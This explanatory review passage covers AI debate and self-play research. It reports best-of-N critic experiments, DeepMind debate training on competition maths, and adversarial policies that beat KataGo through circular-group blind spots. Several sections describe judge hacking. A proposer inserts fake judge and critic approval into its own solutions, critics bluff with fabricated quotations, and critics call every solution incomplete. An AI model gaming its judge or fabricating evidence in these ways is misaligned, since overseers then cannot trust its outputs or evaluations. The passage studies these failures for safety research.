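Without a critic, the proposer selects A, which is wrong. With an ordinary critic, each solution counts at its average score, so the proposer selects B. Optimising the critic to be as strong as possible makes each solution count at its lowest score, but the proposer still selects B.

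Optimising the critic can matter if only one critique finds the flaw. If the other two critiques of A left its score at 0.9, A would average 0.63 and win under an ordinary critic. Only the strongest critic would expose it. But the strongest critic can also make the wrong solution win. If A kept its original scores and one critique invented a convincing flaw in B, B's scores might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. B would still have the higher average, but the strongest critic would favour A because its lowest score would be higher than B's.

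The actual experiment selected less strongly, usually using the expected result of taking the best of ten. If one critique in fifty finds a flaw, at least one in a set of ten will find one about 18% of the time. Selection can therefore bring out abilities that rarely show in a single attempt, as long as the judge rewards them.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2. The judges were weaker open-weight models. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean).

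In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking in programming and Lean. Letting the proposer answer the critique improved accuracy further in programming and on the puzzles, but lowered it in Lean. Optimising the critic or the proposer's reply made no significant difference overall.

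The researchers also tested whether debate helped only because it used more text. They removed the critic and gave the proposer a reasoning budget as long as the longest critique and reply combined. Debate still did better in programming and on the puzzles, but in Lean the extra reasoning helped more.

The benefit from replies seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later exchanges added little. A likely reason is that the critic at Arcadia Alignment was not allowed to concede, so it attacked right solutions as well as wrong ones, which gave the proposer more to correct. The measures also differed, as Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts on one solution, while Gould and colleagues measured which of many solutions ranked highest.

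### Why a stronger critic added so little

A follow-up analysis posted below the Arcadia Alignment results suggests that averaging explains much of the benefit from the critic. Each solution's score from the "unoptimised" critic was an average over many critiques. Averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the most damaging ones helped little, except in programming debates where the proposer could reply. As with the Fermi estimates, averaging does not remove mistakes that nearly all the runs make.

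For the main set, the researchers kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts. Two copies would therefore often both fail, though not necessarily in the same way. But the set left out questions that the model never solved, where a blind spot is most likely. The results were similar on 30 randomly chosen questions, but these too excluded any that the model had never solved in 50 attempts.

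Best-of-N also can't create a correct solution. If all 50 solutions contain the same mistake, the proposer has nothing better to select, even if the critic exposes the mistake every time. In training, the proposer could learn to avoid the mistake and try a different approach.

Two transcripts show what a stronger critic could and couldn't do. In one, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula happened to be right. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In the strongest critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero.

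The true value is 5, because the walk needs one step to reach the end of one arm and four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique correctly identified an input on which the program failed, but it miscalculated the true value. The judge therefore reached the right verdict without learning the right value, and selection rewarded a critique that was only partly correct. If the formula had given 5, the same miscalculation would have counted as evidence against a correct answer.

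The other transcript concerned a program that used a search method unsuited to the problem. The critic identified the method as the weak point but couldn't construct an input on which it failed. It reported that both examples it worked through came out right. The difficulty seems to have been proving the flaw. Optimising the critic reduced accuracy on this question.

The stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten programming questions, largely because it was better at calculating counterexamples. The lack of an overall effect may therefore reflect gains on some questions offset by losses on others. Random error was also large, since stronger selection relies on fewer critiques. Gould and colleagues suggest that harder questions or stronger selection of the proposer's solutions might still reveal a benefit from optimising the critic.

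Another limitation is that the researchers switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, which makes the critics look weaker than current models can be. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic with private reasoning could have discarded the false leads before writing anything.

### When copies discuss instead of compete

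Drawing separate critiques keeps the runs independent, but when copies read one another's answers, a mistake that only some of them made can spread to all of them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) on 2,400 questions covering knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety.

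The copies first answered separately, then read the others' answers and revised their own over three rounds. In the comparison condition, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. The setup included no judge and no incentive for a copy to prove another wrong.

On questions with a known answer, discussion improved accuracy over a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama. But all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after separate reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

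Longer discussion removed nearly all the independence between the copies. On questions where they had disagreed at first, three copies were worth only 1.02–1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70–2.10 after separate reflection. When the copies first split two to one and later all agreed, they settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. A correct copy in the minority therefore often gave up the answer that could have exposed the others' mistake, as the theory of converging opinions predicts.

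Many copies seem to have switched answers before they wrote any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made them choose an answer immediately after they read the other answers. When a copy of Qwen changed its answer, this early choice already matched the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when the copy had only reflected on its own. The difference was smaller for Llama (52% and 35%) and similar for Gemma (49% and 13%).

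A critic that reads the proposer's solution first may also accept it before checking anything and then reason only to justify that choice, although a zero-sum reward would give it a reason to resist. The models in these discussions had only roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

When the researchers swapped the labels so that another copy's response appeared to be the model's own, the model's odds of choosing that response over the alternative rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. The response's position in the prompt had almost no effect. Khullar and colleagues, however, found that stating authorship did not by itself bias a model's ratings. Until someone explains the difference, it seems safer not to tell a critic that the solution comes from a copy of itself.

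### Arguing for an answer that neither copy believes

When debaters are assigned sides and both copies believe the wrong answer, the copy assigned the correct answer has to argue against its own belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied whether doing so puts a debater at a disadvantage.

The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They discarded every question on which rewording changed any model's position, which left 145. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

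All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This is a problem for debate about a shared error, because the copy that defends the false claim is the one arguing for what it believes. Carro and colleagues point out that the difficulty of lying gives the truth no advantage when the debater on the wrong side believes what it says.

However, conviction may explain less of the effect than it seems to. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side in 84.5% of the debates on a given question, regardless of which models were arguing. If the models and the judge tend to hold the same opinions, a debater that defends its own belief will usually be defending the judge's belief too, and could win more often even if conviction did not improve its arguments.

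However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's belief, it generally chose those that contradicted that belief. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and they also tended to offer more evidence and attack the opposing case more directly. A copy assigned to the truth may therefore be able to argue well for it without believing it, even if the judge doesn't always reward the argument.

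The experiment is only indirect evidence about shared factual errors, because none of these questions had a known right answer and the debates were between different models. On a factual question, the copy defending the truth may have an advantage these debaters lacked, because it can ask for something that exists only if the other side is right, such as the code point of the seahorse emoji. On a moral dilemma, the judge usually has nothing comparable to look up.

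## Experiments that train one model to play both sides

A copy that argues weakly for the truth might argue better after training. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training a model to win debates against itself can make a judge more accurate. They trained Llama3-8B on debates about short stories that the judge could not read. The accuracy of a judge built on GPT-4-Turbo rose by four percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time when the debaters could answer each other and 75% when two advocates argued without seeing each other's arguments. One copy always defended the correct answer, so neither had to discover that an answer they both believed was wrong.

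### Training on competition mathematics

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the proposer had to solve each problem from scratch because nobody supplied the correct answer. A critic with the same weights then attacked the solution. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debater model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

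The researchers compared three kinds of training. In RLAIF, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In debate, the judge also read one critique. In RLVR, a program compared the final answer with the known correct one, which gave a rough upper limit for the other two methods. RLAIF and debate used the known answers only to measure results, not as rewards.

For each problem, the training algorithm picked one turn of the debate at random and sampled several versions of it. If it picked the critic's turn, the judge saw several critiques of the same solution, each in a separate debate. A critique that exposed a flaw could then earn a higher reward than the others, so training could reinforce the discovery even if the critic rarely made it.

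| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% is rough because it depends on a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain of two percentage points would close 66% of the gap. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the RLAIF figure pools three. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

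The researchers consider it more important that debate stayed near its peak. Under RLAIF, accuracy rose and then fell during training, so a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop. Debate took longer to peak, partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter and only half of each batch trained the proposer. It then held that level for many more steps.

### What happened to the judge

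To track judge hacking, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It falls whether the judge accepts more wrong solutions or rejects more right ones. These made-up figures for 100 solutions, 70 of them right, show how it behaves:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | Coefficient |
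|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 35 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The RLAIF runs followed the pattern in the second row. The proposer's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer had learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic, approving its own work. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

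In one of the hacked problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer got 128 by assuming that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive at any later point. The proposer's text included imagined approval from both the critic and the judge. The real judge adopted the same assumption and accepted the answer.

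Under debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proposer did not pick up the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. So the critic helped at least partly by stopping the proposer from fooling the judge, which is valuable but different from correcting a false belief that both copies share.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which one model wrote answers and judged them with no critic. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, graded its own answers and trained on the grades. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training. A panel of judges from three families, which accepted an answer only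 when all of them agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Most of the errors that Zhou calls a shared blind spot are not blind spots in the sense used here. The model accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A copy that commits independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. On a real blind spot that error rate is close to 100%, so the limit offers no protection. The critic in the Google DeepMind experiment could work out its own answer in private, but only after reading the proposer's.

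### What the critic learned

Late in training, the critic relied mainly on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or left unjustified, and the judge often accepted these objections. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles earned a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Some critiques found deeper errors. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. It found a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed that some choice of positive numbers reaches it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic replied that at this limit a cubic equation has only one real root, when the problem needs three. The judge checked the point at length and agreed. The critic refuted the answer without giving the true minimum, which is about 15.97.

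The same weights produced both that mistake and the objection to it. However, the case is not good evidence about shared errors, because the researchers did not sample the model repeatedly on the problem. The critic might have caught a mistake that the model does not usually make.

In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a logarithm problem and the critic invented a contradiction in its reasoning. The judge reworked the algebra and upheld the solution. A judge that can do this limits how much a critic gains from bluffing. Together, the two cases show the game working as intended, but Kenton and colleagues picked them to illustrate particular behaviours, so they don't show how common those behaviours were.

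In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed without a word limit on critiques. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to going second, since it can tailor its attack to a finished solution while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Even with a limit, critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. With a 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. The researchers now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

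The researchers are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But the quality of the attacks still matters for a shared error, because training pushes the proposer to change a false answer only if attacks on that answer succeed more often than attacks on the true one would.

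### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers also ran the experiment with a weakened judge, switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Under RLAIF, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further, close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary runs.

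In debates without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, fabricating quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Nearly all of its valid objections concerned mistakes in copying a number or expression from one line to the next. These were probably sampling errors, since a fresh run of the model would usually avoid them.

A rebuttal mainly helps a proposer that is right. In one published debate, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming an error, much as one of its prompts had suggested doing when it found nothing wrong. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. If both copies had been wrong about the derivative, the proposer would have given the same reply. Only the judge could then have caught the mistake, and this judge was unable to do so.

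### Where the gains stopped

In self-play, the win rate can stay steady while both sides improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore let the proposer from each stage of training debate critics from slightly earlier and slightly later stages, and did the same for the critic. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. Neither improved consistently after that.

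The comparison also showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018, in which debaters forget how to attack lies once there are none left. This is reassuring because each side trained only against its opponent's current version. But the compared versions were only 5% of training apart, so slow forgetting might not show up.

The critic therefore stopped improving while the proposer was still wrong on about a quarter of the held-out problems. The critic that the researchers trained with an answer key, described earlier, learned to classify even solutions to problems it had not trained on, so the model was capable of learning more than it did through debate.

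The critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict improved slowly. This suggests that the judge was a bottleneck, although that critic also had to defend correct solutions, which critics don't usually do. If the judge's votes are noisy or the judge won't change its verdict, a critic that recognises a shared error gets little reward for it, so training does little to strengthen whatever ability the critic used.

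A model may also learn persuasive tricks more easily than it learns to find the truth. RLVR improved performance far more on the training problems than on held-out ones, and this gap was much smaller under RLAIF, which uses an AI judge. With only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a great deal for RLVR and only a little for RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues infer that skill at persuading a judge transfers between problems more easily than mathematical skill. Emphatic language might work on every problem, whereas discovering that 91 is not prime helps only when a problem involves 91. A critic trained to earn reward will therefore tend to learn emphatic language first.

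In preliminary runs, the researchers replaced the trained critic with a fixed outside model. This did no better than RLAIF and sometimes did worse. They take this as a sign that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, because the proposer can learn to get past a critic that doesn't change. The best-of-N experiments described earlier are some evidence against this, since strengthening the critic made no significant difference there. Neither result is strong, and the brief report on the preliminary runs doesn't include which critics they used or how long training lasted.

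Even with an answer key, RLVR left 22.7% of held-out answers wrong at its peak, compared with 25.3% for debate, so not all the mistakes that remained after debate training are failures of debate. Much of what the model got wrong may have been too hard to learn from these problems with this amount of training. The 2.6-point gap between the two methods is a better guide than debate's full error rate to what a perfect judge would have added.

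### Whether training removed shared errors

None of these runs isolated the problems that both copies got wrong at the start, and average accuracy cannot show whether training corrected those shared errors. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the last 20. Its accuracy is 70%. If training makes it solve the unreliable 20 three-quarters of the time, accuracy rises to 75%, even though it still never solves the last 20. Another model might always solve 70 problems and never solve the other 30. If training corrects five of those, accuracy also rises from 70% to 75%, but the whole gain comes from correcting shared errors.

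The debater model's accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 74.7%. The published results do not show which of these two patterns the increase followed, but it was probably a mixture of both. Two other findings suggest that much of the gain didn't require the critic to identify deep errors.

In some runs, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers deliberately. Accuracy was much lower at first but recovered to about the usual peak, because the proposer learned from the reward to ignore the instruction. This shows that rewards can remove errors that a model already knows how to avoid. The researchers had prompted the proposer to solve the problem correctly in private before planning its mistake, so these errors are almost the opposite of errors that a model cannot recognize.

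In the other, the researchers gave the handicapped judge a critic instructed to mislead it. Throughout training, the critic kept reporting arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge often accepted them. The proposer's accuracy in mathematics still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

### Critics that attack every solution

A second team, working at the same time, saw the same effect more strongly. They trained Qwen3-30B to play both sides on MATH, a collection of competition math problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on known answers. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

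The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or unproven, in harsh, emotive terms, whether or not it was right. In debates with four turns, it would first write that a solution seemed correct and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Replacing the judge with a copy of the debater model slowed this down but did not prevent it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

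An objection is informative only if the critic makes it more often against wrong solutions than against right ones. The critics studied by Elasky and colleagues, which were free to agree, show the difference. On the grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 37% of the time. As critic, it rejected 78% of wrong solutions and about 1% of right ones. After an objection, the odds that a solution is wrong are therefore

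(0.37 / 0.63) × (0.78 / 0.01) ≈ 46 to 1,

or about 98%. If the critic had rejected every solution, the second factor would be 1 and the probability would stay at 37%.

A critic that always objects can still be useful if its objections depend on the solution. For example, the judge can check a claim that a specific step is false. If the critic instead calls every solution "incomplete", its critiques don't help the judge locate real errors or distinguish an error both copies share from a correct answer.

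The proposer presumably improved under these conditions because the judge could still tell some right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose the judge would accept 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones without a critic, and that harsh critiques cut these figures to 30% and 10%. Being right would then raise the proposer's expected reward by 0.2 instead of 0.6, which still favours right solutions. The improvement would come from the judge's own knowledge, and the critic would weaken the training signal. On problems where the judge can't tell right from wrong, nothing in this game favours right solutions.

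The team's training algorithm made shared errors harder to correct in another way. It sampled eight debates on each problem and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight proposals contain the same wrong answer, training can favour the most persuasive version, but there is no correct answer to reinforce. Even if the critic refuted all eight, every reward would equal the average, so the proposer would get no training signal. A model that finds the right answer once in 50 runs has about a 15% chance of producing it at least once in eight attempts. If it finds the answer once in 1,000 runs, the chance is under 1%.

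When both debaters in the same project proposed their own answers, they often offered essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about superficial details, as one would expect of copies that share a belief. The team preferred a proposer and a critic partly because that format guarantees disagreement, though the harsh critiques show that the disagreement may have nothing to do with the error.

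These results come from one run per condition, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-30B could solve most of the MATH problems, and think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from running out of tokens. A model can usually recognise such mistakes when it has enough tokens to check its work, so the runs probably contained few blind spots for debate to expose.

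It is unclear why debate reduced judge hacking in one experiment while judge hacking grew worse in the other. Kenton and colleagues mention that they used harder problems and more capable models, but say they can't explain in detail why debate kept their judge's performance stable. The two experiments also differed in the judge and the word limits, among other things, and nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

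### Training a critic to estimate probabilities

Prover-estimator debate should be less vulnerable to empty attacks, because the critic has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true and loses reward if its estimates are inaccurate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to debate this way on questions about long stories. Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B, but each then had its own weights, so this was not strictly self-play. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

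The researchers trained the critic directly on these rulings using the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the critic's estimate and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better. If one in five claims is false and the critic can't tell which, it averages 0.20 by always estimating 100%, 0.25 by estimating 50% and 0.16 by estimating 80%. The score therefore rewards the kind of doubt that could expose a shared error without locating it. The researchers used reinforcement learning only for the proposer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

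The training failed at every point where the theory needed it to succeed:

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The critic's estimates become well calibrated | The scores fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The proposer learns to exploit bad estimates | The proposer hardly changed, and its reward stayed negative or near zero |
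| Rulings on the final subclaims are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In one debate after training, the critic's estimates were all close to 50%, although it had access to the story. Larger versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to the size of the models. The evidence for this is weak. The models are very small by current standards and struggled even to break a claim into sensible parts, and the 8-billion-parameter version trained for only 120 iterations. The proposer barely changed during training, so it can't have learned much of a strategy for exploiting the critic, though Guan and Hou describe agents that settle into such strategies.

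Their result is more informative about the critic. It had direct feedback on its estimates, which is easier to learn from than wins and losses, but it still did not learn how much to doubt a claim. Unreliable rulings may be the cause, since a critic can't learn how often a type of claim is false from labels that are often wrong. Guan and Hou suggest first making the rulings dependable, for instance by using claims that a program can check, and then training the critic on a fixed set of subclaims before it plays the game. This would give the critic a better start, but only on the kinds of claim whose answers are already known.

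## Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs and other systems

The debate experiments did not follow any shared error through training, but researchers have identified one in Go that survived a very large amount of self-play. They also have a likely explanation for why neither copy exposed it. Irving and colleagues cited Go as a success for self-play when they proposed debate, so the error also tests their comparison between the two.

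In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learned by playing itself

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. It learns only from games against itself, as its creator, David Wu, describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Both sides use the same neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, the program uses tree search to look ahead through many possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the moves the search rated best and its estimates match the results of the games.

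By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. This adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own side of each game, whereas KataGo learns from both sides. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves, but had no access to the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

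The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without tree search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. Adding a rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely.

The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with the extra rule, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

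KataGo treated large circular groups, whose stones form a closed loop, as safe when the adversary could capture them. In a typical loss, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In each of five positions where KataGo had gone wrong after examining a million possibilities, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

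The adversary plays Go badly. It ranked around 17 kyu on a public server, which is a novice's level, and a team member new to the game beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a customised KataGo. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually any opponent.

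### Why neither copy punished the mistake

In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a group that branches like a tree, each count stops at the end of a branch, but in a large loop it can keep going round and count the same liberties again. Suppose a circular group has four liberties and the group surrounding it has eight. A count that goes round three times gives twelve, so the circular group seems to be winning a capturing race that it is losing.

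Wu is more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. He estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even then, the miscounted group is often safe for other reasons, so the flawed method rarely gives a wrong result.

When such a group appeared in self-play, both copies judged it safe, so one had no reason to surround it and the other had no reason to defend it. The results of their games therefore rarely contradicted the network's estimates. Tree search could reveal the danger, but usually too late. In a sample of 25 losses with a modest amount of search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average about six moves before the capture. In 25 losses where it searched ten million positions per move, the last chance came about eight moves before.

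A different program would not necessarily have helped. Wu says, in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, that he had tested other independently trained programs a couple of years earlier and that they also had great trouble with circular groups. The adversary was the first automated player to aim for these positions. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

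KataGo's network could learn more about these positions. After the discovery, Wu started a small share of self-play games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from boards that already had circular groups on them. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions. KataGo was still playing itself, but one side now started close enough to the capture to find it. Similarly, if the prime-counting debate started with a range close to 91, the critic would soon reach the error.

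### New adversaries against improved defences

The extra training did not remove the weakness. By May 2023, KataGo rarely lost to the original adversary, even when it searched very little. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing circular groups.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The first was Wu's method of starting some games from chosen positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

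| Defence | Weakness exploited | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 version | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 version | Circular groups | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 version | Circular groups | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular groups | 512 | 81% |
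| Vision transformer | Circular groups | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines only about 64 positions per move, so all of these losses were by programs strong enough to beat people. The defences made attacks harder. The attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games, but this fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won 4% of its games when that version examined 4,096 positions, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.

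In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, but the next adversary found a circular group of a slightly different size or shape. People see little difference between these groups and find the attacks about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next. Finding each new attack took far more computing than learning to stop it, about 18 times as much over the whole experiment.

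The experiment with the vision transformer tested part of Wu's explanation. KataGo's usual network passes information between neighbouring points, which could make it hard to detect that a count has returned to its starting point. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but the transformer-based program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning. They acknowledge that the problem could instead lie in deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

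### Games against people in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two (Kang, *'AlphaGo shock' 10 years on*, 2026). According to *South Korean player Shin Jin-seo defeats the AI KataGo!* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game plus extra time for late moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that quickly settled much of the board, then protected his lead. This strategy didn't rely on a blind spot, so the result is little evidence about circular groups.

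A month later, former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the strongest programs by playing messy, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. Phoenix's *Eight-time Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI* (2026) reports that he said people learned this from matches between very weak programs and strong ones. His account is anecdotal but matches what Wang and colleagues found. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the current version. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

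### What the adversary had that a second copy lacked

The adversary had learned much less about Go than KataGo had. Its advantages were that KataGo stayed fixed while it trained and that it was rewarded only for beating KataGo. This supports the idea that an opponent can expose an error without having learned more than its target, as long as it searches for one. The result also counts against relying on ordinary self-play to find errors, since KataGo had played itself for far longer without finding this weakness.

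The adversary did acquire information that KataGo lacked, namely which positions KataGo misjudged. But this information came from the results of games, a source that Young's theory leaves out.

Wang and colleagues changed several things together, so it is less clear which difference from self-play mattered most. The adversary had its own weights and could use KataGo's network to predict replies. It also started from random weights, partly so that it would explore more. In a side experiment, the researchers instead started an adversary from an early version of KataGo, and it learned to beat KataGo with the extra passing rule. However, it did so by exploiting a flaw that the rule had introduced, and it lost to KataGo without the rule. An adversary that starts from an earlier version of the same program can therefore find some weaknesses, but this experiment doesn't show that it would have found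 the problem with circular groups.

The nearest equivalent in debate would be to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic, which is one of the checks Buhl and colleagues suggested. If the critic started from the same weights, this would test whether changing its objective is enough by itself to expose errors the two models share.

Self-play doesn't leave large weaknesses in every game. *GARIP* (2026) describes experiments in which one network learned by playing both sides, then researchers froze it and trained a new opponent against it. Ordinary self-play was easier to exploit in games where training cycles, meaning that each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one, as might happen in rock-paper-scissors. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of the time. Debate training could cycle if critics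 forget how to attack lies, as Irving and colleagues feared, but rare positions seem to explain KataGo's error better than cycling does.

### Where debate differs from Go

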